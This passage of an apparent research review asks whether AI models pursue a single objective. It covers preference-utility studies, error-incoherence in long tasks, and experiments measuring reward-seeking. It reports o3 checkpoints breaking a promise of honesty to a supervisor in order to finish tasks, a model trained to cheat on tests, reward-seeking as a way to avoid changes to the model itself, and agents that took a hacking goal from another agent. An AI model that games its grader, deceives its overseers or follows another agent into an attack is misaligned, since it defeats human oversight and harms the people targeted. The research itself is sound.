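That is good evidence that the habit isn't just noise, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap, which would violate completeness. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and \$3,000, it should prefer \$3,100 to the car. If it keeps answering "A" for every sum between \$2,000 and \$6,000, it has a gap, and averaging over the two orders has recorded the gap as a tie. The steps to \$1,000 and \$10,000 are too large to show which is the case. The models also had no way to decline to choose, so the measure of completeness actually measures decisiveness. Mazeika and colleagues accept that decisiveness alone doesn't show that the preferences are coherent.

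The utilities remained highly correlated across different versions of the questions. The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options, and placed the questions inside long software-engineering tasks.

Changing the character the model plays makes much more difference. The researchers had models answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. So one model can give orderly answers that fit quite different utility functions, and a chat assistant's orderly preferences may belong to the assistant character more than to the model as a whole.

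A model's stated preferences may also differ from the preferences its choices imply. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having any such preference if asked outright. A person with one set of values might do this too, out of embarrassment or dishonesty, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the model has a second objective. But the fitted function, which predicts the model's choices, may not predict its answers to direct questions about its preferences.

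AI agents also take many of their goals from instructions. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent. We could still describe these agents as having one objective, such as following the instructions in front of them, just as we can treat an animal's current goal as part of its state. To predict much from this description, we would also need to know whose instructions an agent will follow when it gets several.

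### Consistent errors and random ones

A model can rank outcomes neatly one pair at a time and still lose track of its aim in a task that takes hundreds of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

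Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would be biased. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its average behaviour is right and all its errors are random.

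Suppose a coding task has a single test, and the model's code passes it with probability $p$. If a pass counts as an error of 0 and a failure as an error of 1, the expected squared error is $1-p$. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$, the share of failures that a fresh attempt would fix.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included answering science questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about the model's attitudes to things like being shut down. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

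One explanation is that long tasks are harder. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for most models. So length itself may not be the cause, and models may instead write more on attempts where they are already struggling.

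Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

An artificial task comes closer to testing whether a model can keep pursuing an objective. The researchers trained models to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a quadratic function. Error-incoherence rose with each step. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

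Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes further than their data. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model can look less coherent by getting better. In the example with one test, a model that passes 10% of the time and one that passes 90% of the time both have a variance of 0.09, but their error-incoherence is 0.1 and 0.9. The second model scores higher only because it has less bias. This makes the results about model size harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain the comparison between shorter and longer attempts, where accuracy hardly differed.

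The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. A wrong answer to a chemistry question usually reveals a gap in knowledge and nothing about goals, and a model with an unwanted goal might still answer correctly. Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the training objectives for these tasks were meaningfully misspecified. They worry that where an objective is misspecified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. For some of the open-ended questions about attitudes, they could measure only how much the wording of the answers varied, and a model can express the same view in many ways.

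Random errors also matter less if the agent can correct them. Averaging the answer probabilities from several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo its actions. But it can sometimes detect and correct an error, as the pump does when rain raises the water level. A noisy controller of this kind can still be minimising a single cost function.

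### Is the objective the reward itself?

If one objective did fit everything a trained model does, the obvious candidate would be the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The agent that ran past the coin was not a reward-seeker in this sense, since it did not need to represent a grader.

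Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to give them different beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task, for which the two possible aims predict different behaviour. They kept the claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or suspect a test.

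They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

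The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned trivial matters of style such as the use of double quotes. When they set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the effect of the documents changed comparatively little during training. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

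They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after separate training that taught it to cheat on tests for reward. On average, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 points and the cheating model's by 86.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts its grader will reward, but weaker evidence that reward is the model's only objective. The upward trend varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task but not others. In tests they designed to elicit it, the two o3 checkpoints chose the action aimed at pleasing the grader in about 40% of transcripts. Their definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

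The result may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one attempt, made during a training course, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

The difference may be due to how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards, with habits that work in only one environment. If 10,000 training episodes are spread over 10 environments, each local habit has 1,000 episodes in which to develop, but with 1,000 environments it has only 10. A model can use reward-seeking in all 10,000 episodes either way. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win out over local habits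 even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because such a goal is reinforced in more situations. It adds that a model which sought reward only to serve a long-term goal would need an extra step of reasoning. If training never exercises that step, it might disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward.

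Arguments like these are mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments with numbers. Apollo Research checked the framework on several training set-ups.

Even if varied training does favour general strategies, reward-seeking is only one of them. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Doing what the user asked is another general strategy, and it earns just as much reward as reward-seeking whenever the grader rewards what the user wanted. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader also rewards something the user didn't want, such as a program that passes its tests without working. So the effect of varied training probably depends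 on how many environments have graders that a model can fool.
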